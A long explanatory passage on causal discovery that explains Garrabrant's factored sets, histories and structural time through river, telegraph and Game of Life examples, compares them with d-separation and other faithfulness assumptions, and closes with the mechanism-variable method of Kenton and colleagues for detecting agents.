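The level is X = 2H + L, the lamp is Y = H, and the log Z equals Y if N = 0 and 1 − Y if N = 1. For instance, if H = 1, L = 0 and N = 1, the level is 2, the lamp is on, and the watchman wrongly records it as off. This outcome has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025.

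No arrows connect X, Y and Z. All three are functions of the same set of factors, and a noisy variable differs from an exact summary only in which of those factors it uses. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected in the interview that a person's model of the world isn't an exact function of the world, because the model can be wrong. The watchman's log can be wrong in this way, and the factor N accounts for its errors.

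### Histories

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. The lamp's history is {H}, the level's is {H, L}, and the log's is {H, N}. A factor belongs to the history only if it can change the variable's value. In one of Rohin Shah's examples, the factors are the three digits of a binary number, and the variable is whether the number is at least 2. The variable's history contains only the first two digits, because the last digit never changes the answer.

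Every variable has a single smallest set of factors that fixes it. Suppose two sets of factors, J and K, each fix the variable, and two outcomes agree on the factors that J and K share. A third outcome can have the first one's values on J and the second one's values everywhere else. It agrees with the first outcome on J and with the second on K, so the variable has the same value in all three. The shared factors alone therefore fix the variable.

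This argument requires the third outcome to be possible, but new information can rule it out. If someone tosses two coins, A and B, and reports that they match, only two outcomes remain, both heads or both tails. Either coin now determines A's result, but the sets {A} and {B} have no element in common. Choosing {A} as the history of A's result and {B} as the history of B's would be arbitrary. It would also be misleading, because the histories would not overlap, which would suggest that the results are independent even though each reveals the other.

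The definition of a conditional history therefore has a second condition. Given an event C, the history of a variable is the smallest set J of factors such that:

1. among the outcomes in C, the factors in J fix the variable;
2. C is a product of a condition on J and a condition on the other factors. In other words, combining the J values of any outcome in C with the remaining values of any other outcome in C always gives an outcome in C.

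For the matching coins, {A} fails the second condition. If we take A from "both heads" and B from "both tails", we get heads and tails, which do not match. The histories of A's result and B's result are therefore both {A, B}. A third coin that the report doesn't mention is in neither history.

Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factor. They are structurally independent given a third variable if, for every value the third variable can take, their conditional histories share no factor. The 2021 papers call this relation orthogonality.

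### The gauge, the lamp and the log in two models

A simpler factored space than the two-bit model treats the river's level as a single factor W with four values and keeps N for the watchman's mistakes. The level and the lamp then both have the history {W}, and the log has the history {W, N}.

Three variables form three pairs, and each pair can be tested with or without knowledge of the third variable, which makes six tests. For each test, the table gives the histories of the two tested variables in each model.

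| Test | Level as one factor | Level as two bits | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | {W} and {W} | {H, L} and {H} | No |
| X and Z | {W} and {W, N} | {H, L} and {H, N} | No |
| Y and Z | {W} and {W, N} | {H} and {H, N} | No |
| X and Y given Z | {W, N} and {W, N} | {H, L, N} and {H, N} | No |
| X and Z given Y | {W} and {N} | {L} and {N} | Yes |
| Y and Z given X | ∅ and {N} | ∅ and {N} | Yes |

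In the last row, knowing the level makes the lamp constant. No factor is needed to fix a constant, so its history is empty (written ∅) and overlaps with no other history. Because of this independence, PC deletes the link between the lamp and the log. In the row above it, the lamp's state is known, so only the watchman's mistakes still affect the log, and they have no effect on the level. The product condition matters in the fourth row. If the log shows 1, either the lamp is on and the watchman made no mistake, or the lamp is off and he made one. That ties N to the level, and N enters both histories.

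Both models match all six results, which no causal graph can do. They also avoid the tie between the chain and the fork. The log is the same function of the same factors whether the watchman reads the lamp or the gauge, so a factored space represents both stories with a single model. This is an improvement for predicting what the records will contain, but it can't help us find out which one the watchman looks at, because the model doesn't distinguish between them.

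We can distinguish the two models using the variable E, which records whether the level is odd or even. E and the lamp are independent when all four levels are equally likely. In the two-bit model their histories are {L} and {H}, so the independence is structural, whereas in the other model both histories are {W} and the independence is a coincidence of the four probabilities.

The two-bit model is less flexible. Because H and L are independent, it can only produce level probabilities that satisfy p₀p₃ = p₁p₂. Suppose the four levels have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The products are then 0.04 and 0.06, so the model cannot fit these probabilities. They can be fitted by using two low bits. H is 1 with probability 0.3, one low bit applies when the river is low and is 1 with probability 3/7, and the other applies when it is high and is 1 with probability 1/3. This space has eight combinations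 of bits for four levels, which is allowed because a variable may take the same value in several outcomes. The lamp's history is still {H}, and the model still matches all six tests.

### Structural time

Garrabrant uses histories to define an order called structural time. One variable is no later than another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly earlier if the other's history also has at least one more factor. Rohin Shah compares this to physics, where everything that could have influenced a cause could also have influenced its effect.

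Any set of factors that fixes a variable also fixes every function of that variable, so the function is never later than the variable. In the two-bit model, the lamp, with history {H}, is strictly earlier than the level, with history {H, L}. If the level is a single factor, the two are simultaneous. The lamp does not come after the level in either model, even though a rising river switches it on.

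This makes sense only if structural time is different from clock time. Structural time orders variables by how many of the basic facts they depend on. When the lock-keeper's coin toss comes before the wind, the high bit comes first in both structural and clock time. But a warning lamp wired to an ordinary gauge can have the same factors and functions, and so the same structural order.

Information-equivalent variables are simultaneous under any choice of factors, because any set of factors that determines one also determines the other. For example, Celsius and Fahrenheit readings have the same history, as do the level X and the reversed scale T = 3 − X.

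The order can also depend on the choice of model. With the level as one factor, the level is strictly earlier than the log. In the two-bit model, neither is earlier, because only the level depends on L and only the log depends on N. But both models imply the same independences among the level, the lamp and the log. Inferring the order from data therefore requires a pattern of independences for which all suitable models give the same order. Such patterns exist for some pairs of yes-or-no variables.

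### Intersection and composition

Structural independence need not satisfy the intersection axiom, which ruled out every causal graph for the river. The log is structurally independent of the level given the lamp, and of the lamp given the level, but its history shares the factor H with the histories of both when we condition on nothing.

Another rule, composition, does carry over. If Z is independent of X and also of Y, composition requires Z to be independent of X and Y taken together. In a factored space, the factors needed to fix a pair of variables are those needed for the first plus those needed for the second. A history that overlaps with neither of these sets cannot overlap with their union. The same reasoning works given an event. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the rules that hold for different kinds of independence, and for these two axioms the result is:

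| | Intersection | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| d-separation | Holds | Holds |
| Structural independence | Can fail | Holds |
| Independence in a probability distribution | Can fail | Can fail |

Factored spaces thus remove one of the two restrictions that graphs impose, but the other still excludes some distributions. For example, whether two fair coins match is independent of each coin separately. If both independences were structural, then by composition the match would be structurally independent of the two coins together. Since the two coins determine the match, it would then be structurally independent of itself, which is possible only for a constant.

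So no factored space is a perfect map for two fair coins and their match. This is arguably right, since the pattern is a numerical coincidence. But a program that randomises with fair bits, as encryption software does, produces such patterns by design, and a factored space would treat them as coincidences.

### From a causal graph to a factored space

Every causal graph over variables with finitely many values has a corresponding factored space. For each variable, the space has one factor for each combination of values its parents can take. This factor gives the value the variable takes when its parents have those values.

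The garden needs nine factors, one for each probability that describes it. Rain, for example, has two factors: one determines whether it rains in the dry season and the other whether it rains in the wet season. The season on a given day determines which one applies, so rain's history contains three factors, the season factor and both rain factors. Once the season is known to be dry, rain depends only on its dry-season factor and the sprinkler only on its own, separate dry-season factor. Rain and sprinkler are therefore structurally independent given the season, as d-separation also implies.

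Matthias Mayer, one of Garrabrant's co-authors, proved in a bachelor's thesis that the two criteria always agree for the variables of the graph. Mayer also defined interventions in these spaces and showed that they give the same probabilities as in the graph. This is plausible because making it rain regardless of the season amounts to setting both rain factors to "rain".

The factors have to be independent, so knowing whether it would rain on a given day if the season were dry doesn't help predict whether it would rain that day if the season were wet. No record of the garden could confirm this, since each day has only one season. The assumption doesn't harm predictions about the four recorded variables, but it matters for questions about what would have happened on the same day under different conditions.

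Applied mechanically to the river, the construction gives the lamp four factors, one for each level. Each factor can take either value, so the space allows for a faulty lamp, and the lamp and the log are not structurally independent given the level. To make the relation exact, so that the lamp never fails, one has to delete those four factors and write the lamp Y directly as a function of the level X.

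With this change, structural independence covers the cases that D-separation misses. The reversed scale T determines the level X, so given T, X has an empty history and is structurally independent of the rain. In the mill example, the total flow C and one tributary's flow B determine the other tributary's flow A, so given B and C, A also has an empty history and is structurally independent of the mill's output. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter here, because a conditional history depends only on which outcomes remain possible.

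The amplifier is a more useful test, because d-separation misses independences in a causal graph that includes both the total gain and the individual transistors' gains. Suppose the voltages take finitely many values, and let the factors be the input, a noise factor for each transistor and another for the loudspeaker. If the distortion depends only on the total gain and the loudspeaker's noise, then once the total is fixed, the distortion's history contains only that noise. The noise has no effect on the first transistor's gain, so this gain is structurally independent of the distortion given the total. If the distortion instead depends on A + 2B, the total A + B generally doesn't determine that quantity, and the histories overlap. A single model can therefore include the total and the individual gains, and express the claim that the gains affect the distortion only through their total.

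However, deleting the lamp's factors also removes what an intervention on the lamp would have set. With only H, L and N, the model has no outcome in which the lamp is on while the river is low, so it cannot represent someone switching the lamp on by hand at that time.

We can add a factor S for a manual switch, with the values automatic, on and off. The lamp's history becomes {H, S}, and the lamp is no longer a function of the level. The log's history is {H, S, N} if the watchman reads the lamp and {H, N} if he reads the gauge. The chain and the fork are now different models, because the level and the log are structurally independent given the lamp in the chain but not in the fork. So a factored space can represent whether the watchman reads the lamp or the gauge, provided someone sometimes uses the switch.

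### The theorem and the idea of its proof

The main theorem connects histories to probabilities. Two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are independent given that third variable in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as generalizing the corresponding theorem for d-separation.

Soundness, the direction from histories to probabilities, follows from the product condition. Suppose Z = z, and let J be the history of X given this event. By the product condition, the event restricts the factors in J and the other factors separately, so the two groups remain independent. X depends only on the factors in J. If the history of Y shares no factor with J, then Y depends only on the other factors, so X and Y are independent given Z = z.

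Completeness says that there are no further independences that hold whatever the factors' probabilities are. Its proof turns probabilities into polynomials. For two coins, let a₁ and a₀ be the probabilities that the first shows heads and tails, and b₁ and b₀ those for the second. The sum over all four outcomes can be written as a product:

a₁b₁ + a₁b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₀b₀ = (a₁ + a₀)(b₁ + b₀).

The probability that the coins match is a₁b₁ + a₀b₀, which cannot be written as a product of simpler polynomials. In general, the probability of an event splits into a product of polynomials in the same way that the event splits into separate conditions on groups of factors. The polynomial for a match does not split because matching is a single condition on both coins.

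The argument then runs as follows.

1. If X and Y are independent given Z = z, then P(x, y, z) · P(z) = P(x, z) · P(y, z) for all values x and y. All four terms are polynomials in the factors' probabilities.
2. If this equation holds for every choice of those probabilities, the two sides must be the same polynomial. (Rescaling gets rid of the requirement that each factor's probabilities sum to 1.)
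3. A polynomial splits into irreducible pieces in only one way, much as a whole number splits into primes. Each piece of P(z) must therefore divide P(x, z) or P(y, z).
4. If a piece divides P(x, z), then learning that X = x imposes no further condition on the group of factors behind that piece.
5. Suppose a group does matter to X. For some value x, its piece does not divide P(x, z), so it must divide P(y, z) for every y. The group then has no bearing on Y. No group matters to both variables, and their histories share no factor.

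If two variables are not structurally independent, some polynomial equation of the kind in step 1 fails for at least one choice of probabilities. By Meek's argument, that equation then holds only on a set of zero volume. The argument did not cover exact relations in causal graphs, but it does in a factored space, where they are part of the functions and the only parameters are the probabilities of the factors. Drawing those probabilities from a smooth distribution therefore almost never produces an independence that is not structural, however many variables are exact summaries of others.

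The theorem does not resolve the two older objections to faithfulness, which concern near-cancellations in finite samples and systems designed to cancel effects. Assuming that an observed independence is structural requires a reason to think nobody tuned the factors.

### A process without noise

The framework applies even to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which has no noise after the start. The game takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The starting pattern therefore determines every later state exactly.

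On a large finite board, each starting cell can be a factor, alive or dead with its own probability. A cell's state after one step depends on nine starting cells, the cell itself and its eight neighbours, and all nine belong to its history. After two steps the history lies within a square of 25 starting cells, and after ten steps within one of 441. If two cells are more than 20 columns apart, their ten-step squares do not overlap, so their states are still structurally independent.

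A causal graph of the game would have a node for each cell at each step, with nine arrows into every node after the start. It would satisfy the Markov condition but be badly unfaithful, because nine starting cells determine each cell at step one, just as the level determines the lamp.

In the factored space, observing a later cell can make earlier cells dependent, much as conditioning on a collider does. For example, if a cell is alive after one step, at most four of the nine starting cells around it were alive. This observation makes any two of those nine cells, which were independent before, structurally dependent.

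The same model also covers larger patterns. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Whether a given five-by-five window contains a glider at step 40 is a function of the starting cells, and its history lies within an 85-by-85 square of them. One can therefore ask whether the glider's presence there is structurally independent of the state of a single cell elsewhere.

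Structural time follows the steps of the game loosely. The square of starting cells that can influence a given cell grows with every step, which is a discrete version of the analogy from physics. But the whole board's state at step one is a function of its starting state, so it cannot be structurally later. Since every starting cell affects some cell at step one, the two whole-board states have the same history and are simultaneous. This is true even though the game loses information, as when a lone live cell dies and leaves an empty board. If a process computes new states from old ones without random input, its complete state never becomes structurally later.

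### Where the factors come from

The theorem applies once someone has chosen the factors, but it gives no method for choosing them. In the river example, the level can be left as one factor or split into two bits in three ways. There are three ways to divide the four levels into equal halves: high or low, odd or even, and middle (1 or 2) or outer (0 or 3). Any two of these divisions determine the level, and therefore the third division, so any two can serve as the factors. The table shows the resulting histories.

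| Factors for the level | High or low (the lamp) | Odd or even | Middle or outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level itself, W | {W} | {W} | {W} |
| High H and odd L | {H} | {L} | {H, L} |
| High H and middle M | {H} | {H, M} | {M} |
| Odd L and middle M | {L, M} | {L} | {M} |

When all four levels are equally likely, every row fits the data exactly, including the watchman's log. The three divisions are also pairwise independent. Each two-bit model makes one of these independences structural and treats the other two as coincidences, and the symmetry gives no reason to prefer one row to another. Yet structural time differs between the rows, with the lamp strictly earlier than the level in the second and third and simultaneous with it in the first and last.

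Suppose the bits are biased, so that H is 1 with probability 0.3 and L is 1 with probability 0.4. Then only the pair in the second row (high or low, odd or even) is independent, so the data rule out the third and fourth rows. The first row can still fit, but only if that independence is a coincidence.

A set with a prime number of elements can't be split, since the numbers of answers to the questions must multiply to its size, so a gauge with five levels has only the trivial factorization. We can still model the river with several factors, because we can always build a larger space and let several outcomes give the same level, as with the two low bits. The number of possible models therefore has no limit, and the recorded values don't directly contain the factors.

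Rohin Shah suggests that the choice of factorization depends partly on the questions one wants to ask. The six-item menu factors into type of food and temperature, or into first letter and number of words, and the first factorization is more helpful to someone wondering which items need a glass. One hoped-for use of the theory is to treat an agent and its environment as two factors that together determine the world. This model assumes that the two are independent. It can describe an agent well once someone has picked it out, but it can't be evidence that they chose the right boundary between the agent and its environment.

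### Infinite spaces and decidable inference

The theorem as stated covers finitely many factors with finitely many values. Conditioning on continuous variables, such as height or river flow, is awkward because each exact value has probability zero. Mayer's thesis extends the framework to general measure spaces, which include continuous variables, but only for unconditional independence. Mayer's later work, from December 2024, handles the conditional case by making the history random, so the set of factors that matters to X given Z may vary from one outcome to another. Two variables are then structurally independent given Z when, with probability one, their histories share no factor.

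The thesis also settles a question that Garrabrant had left open. The problem is to determine, from a list of independences and dependences, whether every factored space that matches the list puts one variable before another. Mayer proved that this is decidable for finite variables, so a program can always reach an answer in a finite number of steps, even though it can't check infinitely many spaces one at a time. Decidability doesn't guarantee a fast answer, and in a comment written around then, Mayer named efficient inference as the likely next task.

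## Two yes-or-no variables: inferring order with factored sets

A telegraph office sends one message a day, either yes (1) or no (0). Let X be the message sent, which is yes on 30% of days, and Y the message that arrives. Interference reverses the message on 20% of days, regardless of what was sent. Someone finds a long record of X and Y in two columns without headings. PC can link the columns but cannot tell which column holds the sent messages. Factored sets, the 2021 form of factored spaces, can tell by using a third variable computed from the record. This variable, V, is 1 if the two columns differ and 0 if they match, a function known as exclusive or (XOR).

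| Sent X | Received Y | Differ V | Yes sent on 30% of days | Yes sent on 50% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

When yes is sent on 30% of days, V is independent of X, because the columns differ on 20% of the days when yes was sent (0.06/0.30) and 20% of the days when no was sent (0.14/0.70). But V depends on Y, because the columns differ on 37% of the days when yes arrived and only 10% of the days when no arrived. Garrabrant's method infers from V's independence of X that X comes before Y.

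### Where the variables come from

Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, argues that Pearl's method does not infer order from statistics alone, because someone has already chosen the variables. For example, a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may reason correctly from the wrong variables. In the comments on a 2021 talk, *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant gives another example. Instead of tar and cancer, a researcher could have recorded the total amount of bad stuff in the body and the ratio of tar to cancer, and the data do not show which pair to draw arrows between.

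In the telegraph record, for example, PC can already orient the link between X and Y if V is added as a third column. It finds that X and V are independent and that both depend on Y, so it returns X → Y ← V, as it did for the two tributaries and their total.

But nothing in PC explains why V should be added and other functions of the record left out. One could try adding all of them. Each way of sorting the four possible days into groups is a partition, and each partition is a variable. There are 15:

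- one puts all four days together and is constant;
- seven make two groups, including X, Y, V and "both messages were yes";
- six make three groups;
- one keeps all four days apart, and so records the full pair of messages.

The full pair determines all the other variables, so PC would delete the links between them. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that causal graphs are powerful when the relevant variables are known and at the same level of abstraction. Factored sets are meant for cases where the variables are unknown or at different levels.

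### An order that holds in every model

The method starts from an orthogonality database, which consists of two lists. One contains cases where two partitions are structurally independent given a third, and the other contains cases where they are not. The usual way to fill the lists is to test data for independence and treat every independence found as structural.

A model of the database is a factored space and a function from its outcomes to the observed ones, such that every statement on both lists holds. Several outcomes may give the same observation, so a model can contain hidden factors. The database implies that A comes before B if, in every model, B's history contains every factor in A's and at least one more.

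Adding a statement to the database can only rule out models, so it never undoes a conclusion, and a proof can use only the statements it needs. However, a contradictory database has no models, so every claim about order is trivially true. One therefore has to check that at least one model exists.

In the telegraph example, two statements are enough to infer the order: X is structurally independent of V, and V is not constant. A model with X and V as its factors satisfies both. In Garrabrant's proof, which follows, H(X) denotes the history of X.

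1. Y and V together determine X, because X equals Y on days when the columns match and its opposite on other days. So every factor in H(X) is in H(Y) or H(V).
2. H(X) and H(V) share no factor, so all of H(X) lies in H(Y).
3. X and Y together determine V, so by the same reasoning all of H(V) lies in H(Y).
4. V is not constant, so H(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in H(Y) but not in H(X). X therefore comes before Y.

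The proof allows for any number of hidden factors, including a common cause of X and Y. The interference comes before Y by the same argument.

With a third variable, the method can order a whole chain. Suppose a clerk copies the arriving message into a ledger, Z, and sometimes makes mistakes, which may be more frequent with one message than with the other. The ledger depends on both X and V, but is independent of each once Y is known, and knowing Y does not make it constant. Garrabrant proves that these facts, together with the independence of X and V, imply the order X, Y, Z. Without V, PC would return the chain X – Y – Z with no arrowheads.

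Garrabrant hopes that the method can also identify good concepts. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. Garrabrant, adapting a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, calls the symbol grue if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and bleen otherwise. Someone who records only number and grueness can recover the colour by XOR. If number and colour are independent, both come before grueness, which suggests that they are the more primitive properties.

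### When the independence is a coincidence

When yes and no are equally common, as in the last column of the table, the sent and received messages differ on 20% of days whichever message was sent, and also on 20% of days whichever message arrived. V is therefore independent of both X and Y, so the rule puts X before Y and Y before X.

This happens whenever X and Y are each 1 with probability ½, however they are related. If both are 1 with probability a, then both are 0 with probability a, and each of the other two combinations has probability ½ − a. The probability that they differ is therefore 1 − 2a given either value of X alone, or of Y alone. No factored space fits these data, for the same reason that none fits two fair coins and whether they match.

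Splitting variables at their medians produces this pattern automatically. A commenter on *Finite Factored Sets* suggested letting X be whether a person is above median height and Y whether they are above median age. Each has probability one half by definition, so the independence is not evidence about height or age. Garrabrant replied that one should not use probabilities of one half in this framework without a specific reason. If X and Y were instead whether a person is among the tallest 30% and the oldest 30%, V would generally depend on both variables, and the rule would give no order.

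At least the contradiction is visible here. Garrabrant told AXRP that one can treat every observed independence as structural and see whether the results conflict. Other coincidences produce no such conflict. Suppose 38% of patients have a disease (Y), and a test for it (X) is positive for about 63% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. About 30% of all results are then positive, and 20% of positive results and 20% of negative results are wrong. Before rounding, these are exactly the telegraph's probabilities, so the rule puts the test result before the disease. The match need not be an accident, since a clinic might set the test's threshold to make positive and negative results equally reliable.

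The method therefore needs its own version of faithfulness, which Garrabrant calls general position. The probabilities must not take special values that create independences the structure does not imply.

The telegraph example itself relies on two error rates being equal. The same commenter asked about owning a car on Monday (X) and on Tuesday (Y). Monday comes first, but if people without a car are more likely to get one than owners are to lose theirs, V depends on X and the rule gives no order. The rule applies only if the two changes are equally likely, which also looks like a coincidence, so the commenter asked which coincidences were acceptable. Garrabrant answered that general position is relative to a type of structure. In the telegraph example, one source of interference acts on both messages, so the error rates are equal because of the structure. In the medical test, two separate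 error rates happen to satisfy an equation. The distinction is reasonable, but the data look the same in both cases, so applying it requires knowing something about how the data arose.

Probabilities of exactly one half are also hard to dismiss as rare. Garrabrant said on AXRP that a reasoner with no information about a coin may assign exactly one half to heads by the principle of indifference. Filan added that a computer can output only countably many numbers, so the probabilities it can assign form a set that has probability zero under a smooth distribution.

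Garrabrant tentatively proposes to fix this by adding symmetries to the model, such as one that swaps heads and tails, which would make a coin's fairness part of the structure. But some independences would then come from the symmetries, so an observed independence would no longer show that two histories are disjoint. Garrabrant did not yet have a theorem for this version.

### What "before" means

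Even when general position holds, an inferred order may not be a causal one. Another example from the comments on *Finite Factored Sets* involves ten envelopes with numbers inside. Bob ends up knowing all ten numbers and Alice knows three of them, but this can happen in several ways:

- Alice looks in three envelopes and Bob looks in all ten.
- Alice looks in three and tells Bob, who looks in the other seven.
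- Bob looks in all ten and tells Alice three of the numbers.

In every case, the history of Alice's knowledge has three factors, and the history of Bob's has the same three plus seven more. So Alice's knowledge comes strictly before Bob's, even when she got it from him. The commenter concluded that "before" means something like "depends on fewer basic facts".

Someone else replied that the contents of three envelopes do seem to be causally upstream of the contents of ten. If Alice could misread a number, what she perceived would depend on something besides the envelopes, and would no longer come strictly before what Bob perceived. If she could not misread one, nobody could change her perception without changing the envelopes. Garrabrant endorsed this reply and called it a good pointer to the largest disagreement with Pearl's theory of time. For Garrabrant, a variable is nothing more than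 its information, so it makes no sense to ask which of two exact copies a third variable responds to.

The commenter then supposed that Alice also looks in an envelope that Bob never sees, and later forgets its contents. Her knowledge then comes before Bob's only once she has forgotten. Garrabrant accepted this. Her remaining knowledge is a coarser variable than her original knowledge, and a coarser variable can have a different place in the order.

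Garrabrant offered partial answers to the question of what a scientist can conclude from an inferred order, but wrote, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign." If X comes before Y, anything structurally independent of Y is also structurally independent of X, so a measurement that is useless for learning about Y is also useless for learning about X. If X and Y both appear in a causal graph without exact relations or coincidental independences, the graph should also contain a path of arrows from X to Y. This last answer is the closest to an ordinary causal claim, but it assumes there are none of the exact relations that factored sets were meant to handle.

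### XOR in ordinary causal discovery

Researchers who work with causal graphs have studied the XOR pattern too. Suppose two switches control a hallway light, which is on when they are in different positions. Each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, and the sensor that records the light is occasionally wrong. The two switches and the recorded light are pairwise independent, but knowing any two of them helps predict the third. PC deletes every link, as it did for the two coins and their match.

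Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, propose 2-adjacency faithfulness, an assumption that keeps these links. Ordinary search assumes that directly linked variables stay dependent whatever else is known. 2-adjacency faithfulness allows an exception if the two variables belong to a trio in which every pair is dependent given the third, whatever other variables are also known.

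They prove that such a trio must contain a collider, but three colliders fit the hallway equally well. The light could depend on the two switches, or either switch could depend on the other switch and the light. A fourth variable can break the tie. Suppose the power sometimes fails, so the light is on only when the switches are in different positions and the power is working. Power is then related to the light, but it is related to a switch only when the states of both the light and the other switch are known. This pattern shows that the light is the collider and that power affects it. If the extra variable instead affected one of the switches, the tie would remain.

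Marx and colleagues also adapt an existing algorithm, Grow and Shrink, to find a target variable's direct causes, direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The original adds one variable at a time if it is informative about the target given those already chosen. Their version also checks whether a variable becomes informative when considered together with one more, which lets it find both switches. They prove it works under assumptions weaker than faithfulness, but leave an algorithm for whole graphs to future work.

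2-adjacency faithfulness does not cover variables that are exact summaries of others. If the sensor were perfect and someone's sleep depended on the light, the two switches would determine the light. Given the switches, the light would then be independent of sleep, so the link between light and sleep would fail the test. For fair switches, though, the assumption keeps the links and leaves their direction open, which is more useful than a contradictory database.

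Lee and Spekkens (2015), in *Causal inference via algebraic geometry*, study two yes-or-no variables. Independence tests can only show whether the two are causally connected. To learn more, Lee and Spekkens start from a candidate structure with hidden variables, write the observed probabilities in terms of the hidden variables' probabilities, and eliminate the hidden variables' probabilities algebraically.

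The telegraph gives a small example. Let a be the chance that yes was sent and b the chance of a reversal, and write p₀₁ for the probability that X = 0 and Y = 1. Then p₀₀ = (1 − a)(1 − b), p₀₁ = (1 − a)b, p₁₀ = ab and p₁₁ = a(1 − b). Eliminating a and b gives

p₀₀ · p₁₀ = p₀₁ · p₁₁.

Both sides equal 0.0336 in the record. If Y had been the message sent, the equation would be p₀₀ · p₀₁ = p₁₀ · p₁₁, but here its sides are 0.0784 and 0.0144. Fair messages satisfy both equations. The first equation is equivalent to the independence of X and V. A commenter on Garrabrant's talk noticed that it resembles the test used with additive noise models.

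Lee and Spekkens catalogue every class of structure that the observed probabilities can distinguish when there are at most four yes-or-no hidden variables. Garrabrant suggests a similar extension of factored sets. A space with n two-valued factors has n free probabilities, while a distribution over m observed outcomes has m − 1 free probabilities. If n is smaller than m − 1, the distribution must lie on a lower-dimensional surface, whose shape could reveal something about the order even if no two variables are independent.

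### The cost of considering every partition

Considering every partition quickly becomes impractical. The table shows the number of partitions and the number of triples that a complete orthogonality database must classify, where a triple is any choice of two partitions and a third to condition on.

| Yes-or-no variables | Possible outcomes | Partitions | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 15 | 3,375 |
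| 3 | 8 | 4,140 | about 71 billion |
| 4 | 16 | about 10.5 billion | about 10³⁰ |

Many of these triples are trivial or repeat one another, and a proof may need only a few of them, as the telegraph proof did, but someone has to find those few. Garrabrant describes two naive ways to automate the search. A program could look for a model in which a proposed order fails, or for a proof like the one above. Mayer's later proof of decidability does not provide a fast method. In the comments on *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant listed as an open problem writing a program that works efficiently even on small examples.

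Limited data also make the order harder to infer. Garrabrant told AXRP that this kind of inference makes most sense for a trial that one can repeat "an obnoxious number of times". Suppose the telegraph office sends yes on 48% of days instead of 30%. V now depends on Y, but only slightly. The columns differ on 21.3% of the days when yes arrived and 18.8% of the others. A standard test at the 5% level needs about 3,700 days, or ten years of messages, to have an even chance of detecting the dependence. With fewer days, the record will usually appear to support both orders. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* works out its two examples by hand and provides neither a program nor a procedure for finite samples.

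## A mouse on ice: finding decisions by experiment

Someone who can switch the lamp on by hand could find out in a few nights whether the watchman reads the lamp or the gauge, which a year of records could not show. Experiments may also help to identify agents. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

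### Decision rules as variables

A mouse stands on the middle of three squares in a row and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The causal graph is Choice → Position → Meal, where Meal is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. A mouse that has learned this always goes right. The best choice changes if someone moves the cheese, or makes the floor so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the wrong side:

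| Chance of landing on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Value of going right | Value of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Within any one row the mouse always makes the same choice, so records from a single row contain no sign that the choice matters or that the mouse has a reason for it. To represent the reason, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable, which they call an object-level variable. A mechanism variable stands for how an object-level variable responds to its causes. The mouse example has three:

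- Rule, the mouse's decision rule, governs Choice.
- Ice, the chance of landing on the chosen side, governs Position.
- Placement, the chance that the cheese is on the right, governs Meal.

There are two kinds of intervention. An object-level intervention changes a value after the mouse has settled on its rule, as when someone carries the mouse to the left square in a single trial. A mechanism intervention, such as moving the cheese in every trial, changes how a variable responds, and the mouse has time to learn of the change. In practice, an experimenter could run many trials until the mouse stops learning and then infer its rule from what it does, though determining the rule exactly would take infinitely many trials.

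When a mouse learns about the ice and the cheese, the causal graph gains two arrows between mechanism variables, Ice → Rule ← Placement. Many methods of causal discovery, including IGCI, assume no such arrows exist, but Kenton and colleagues treat this kind of dependence as evidence of an agent. They also note that the arrow from Placement to Rule runs against the order of events, since the mouse chooses before it finds any cheese. This fits Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past, through the agent's model of the future.

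### Drawing the graph

The first algorithm finds the arrows by a procedure called leave-one-out causal discovery. For each ordered pair of variables W and V, it works as follows:

1. Fix all the other variables, mechanism variables included.
2. Change W and check whether the distribution of V changes.
3. Repeat this for every combination of values of the fixed variables. If V ever changes, draw an arrow from W to V.

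The mouse example has six variables and therefore 30 ordered pairs. These are some of the results:

- **Choice and Position.** Making the mouse go left instead of right changes where it lands, so there is an arrow.
- **Choice and Meal.** Once the mouse's position is fixed, the direction it chose makes no difference to whether it gets the cheese. There is no arrow.
- **Placement and Rule.** With the ice fixed at 0.75, moving the cheese from right to left changes the mouse's rule. There is an arrow.
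- **Placement and Choice.** If the mouse has to follow a fixed rule, moving the cheese doesn't affect its choice. There is no arrow.

The procedure finds seven arrows: two between object-level variables, two between mechanism variables, and one from each mechanism variable to the variable it governs. Given the results of all possible experiments, it always returns the correct graph, even if the graph has cycles, which can arise when two agents adapt to each other's rules.

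Even if each of the six variables had only two settings, the procedure would need 192 different experiments. With 20 such variables, it would need more than ten million. The mouse must also have time to learn whenever Rule is left free. Kenton and colleagues mention that more efficient algorithms exist, but these usually need further assumptions.
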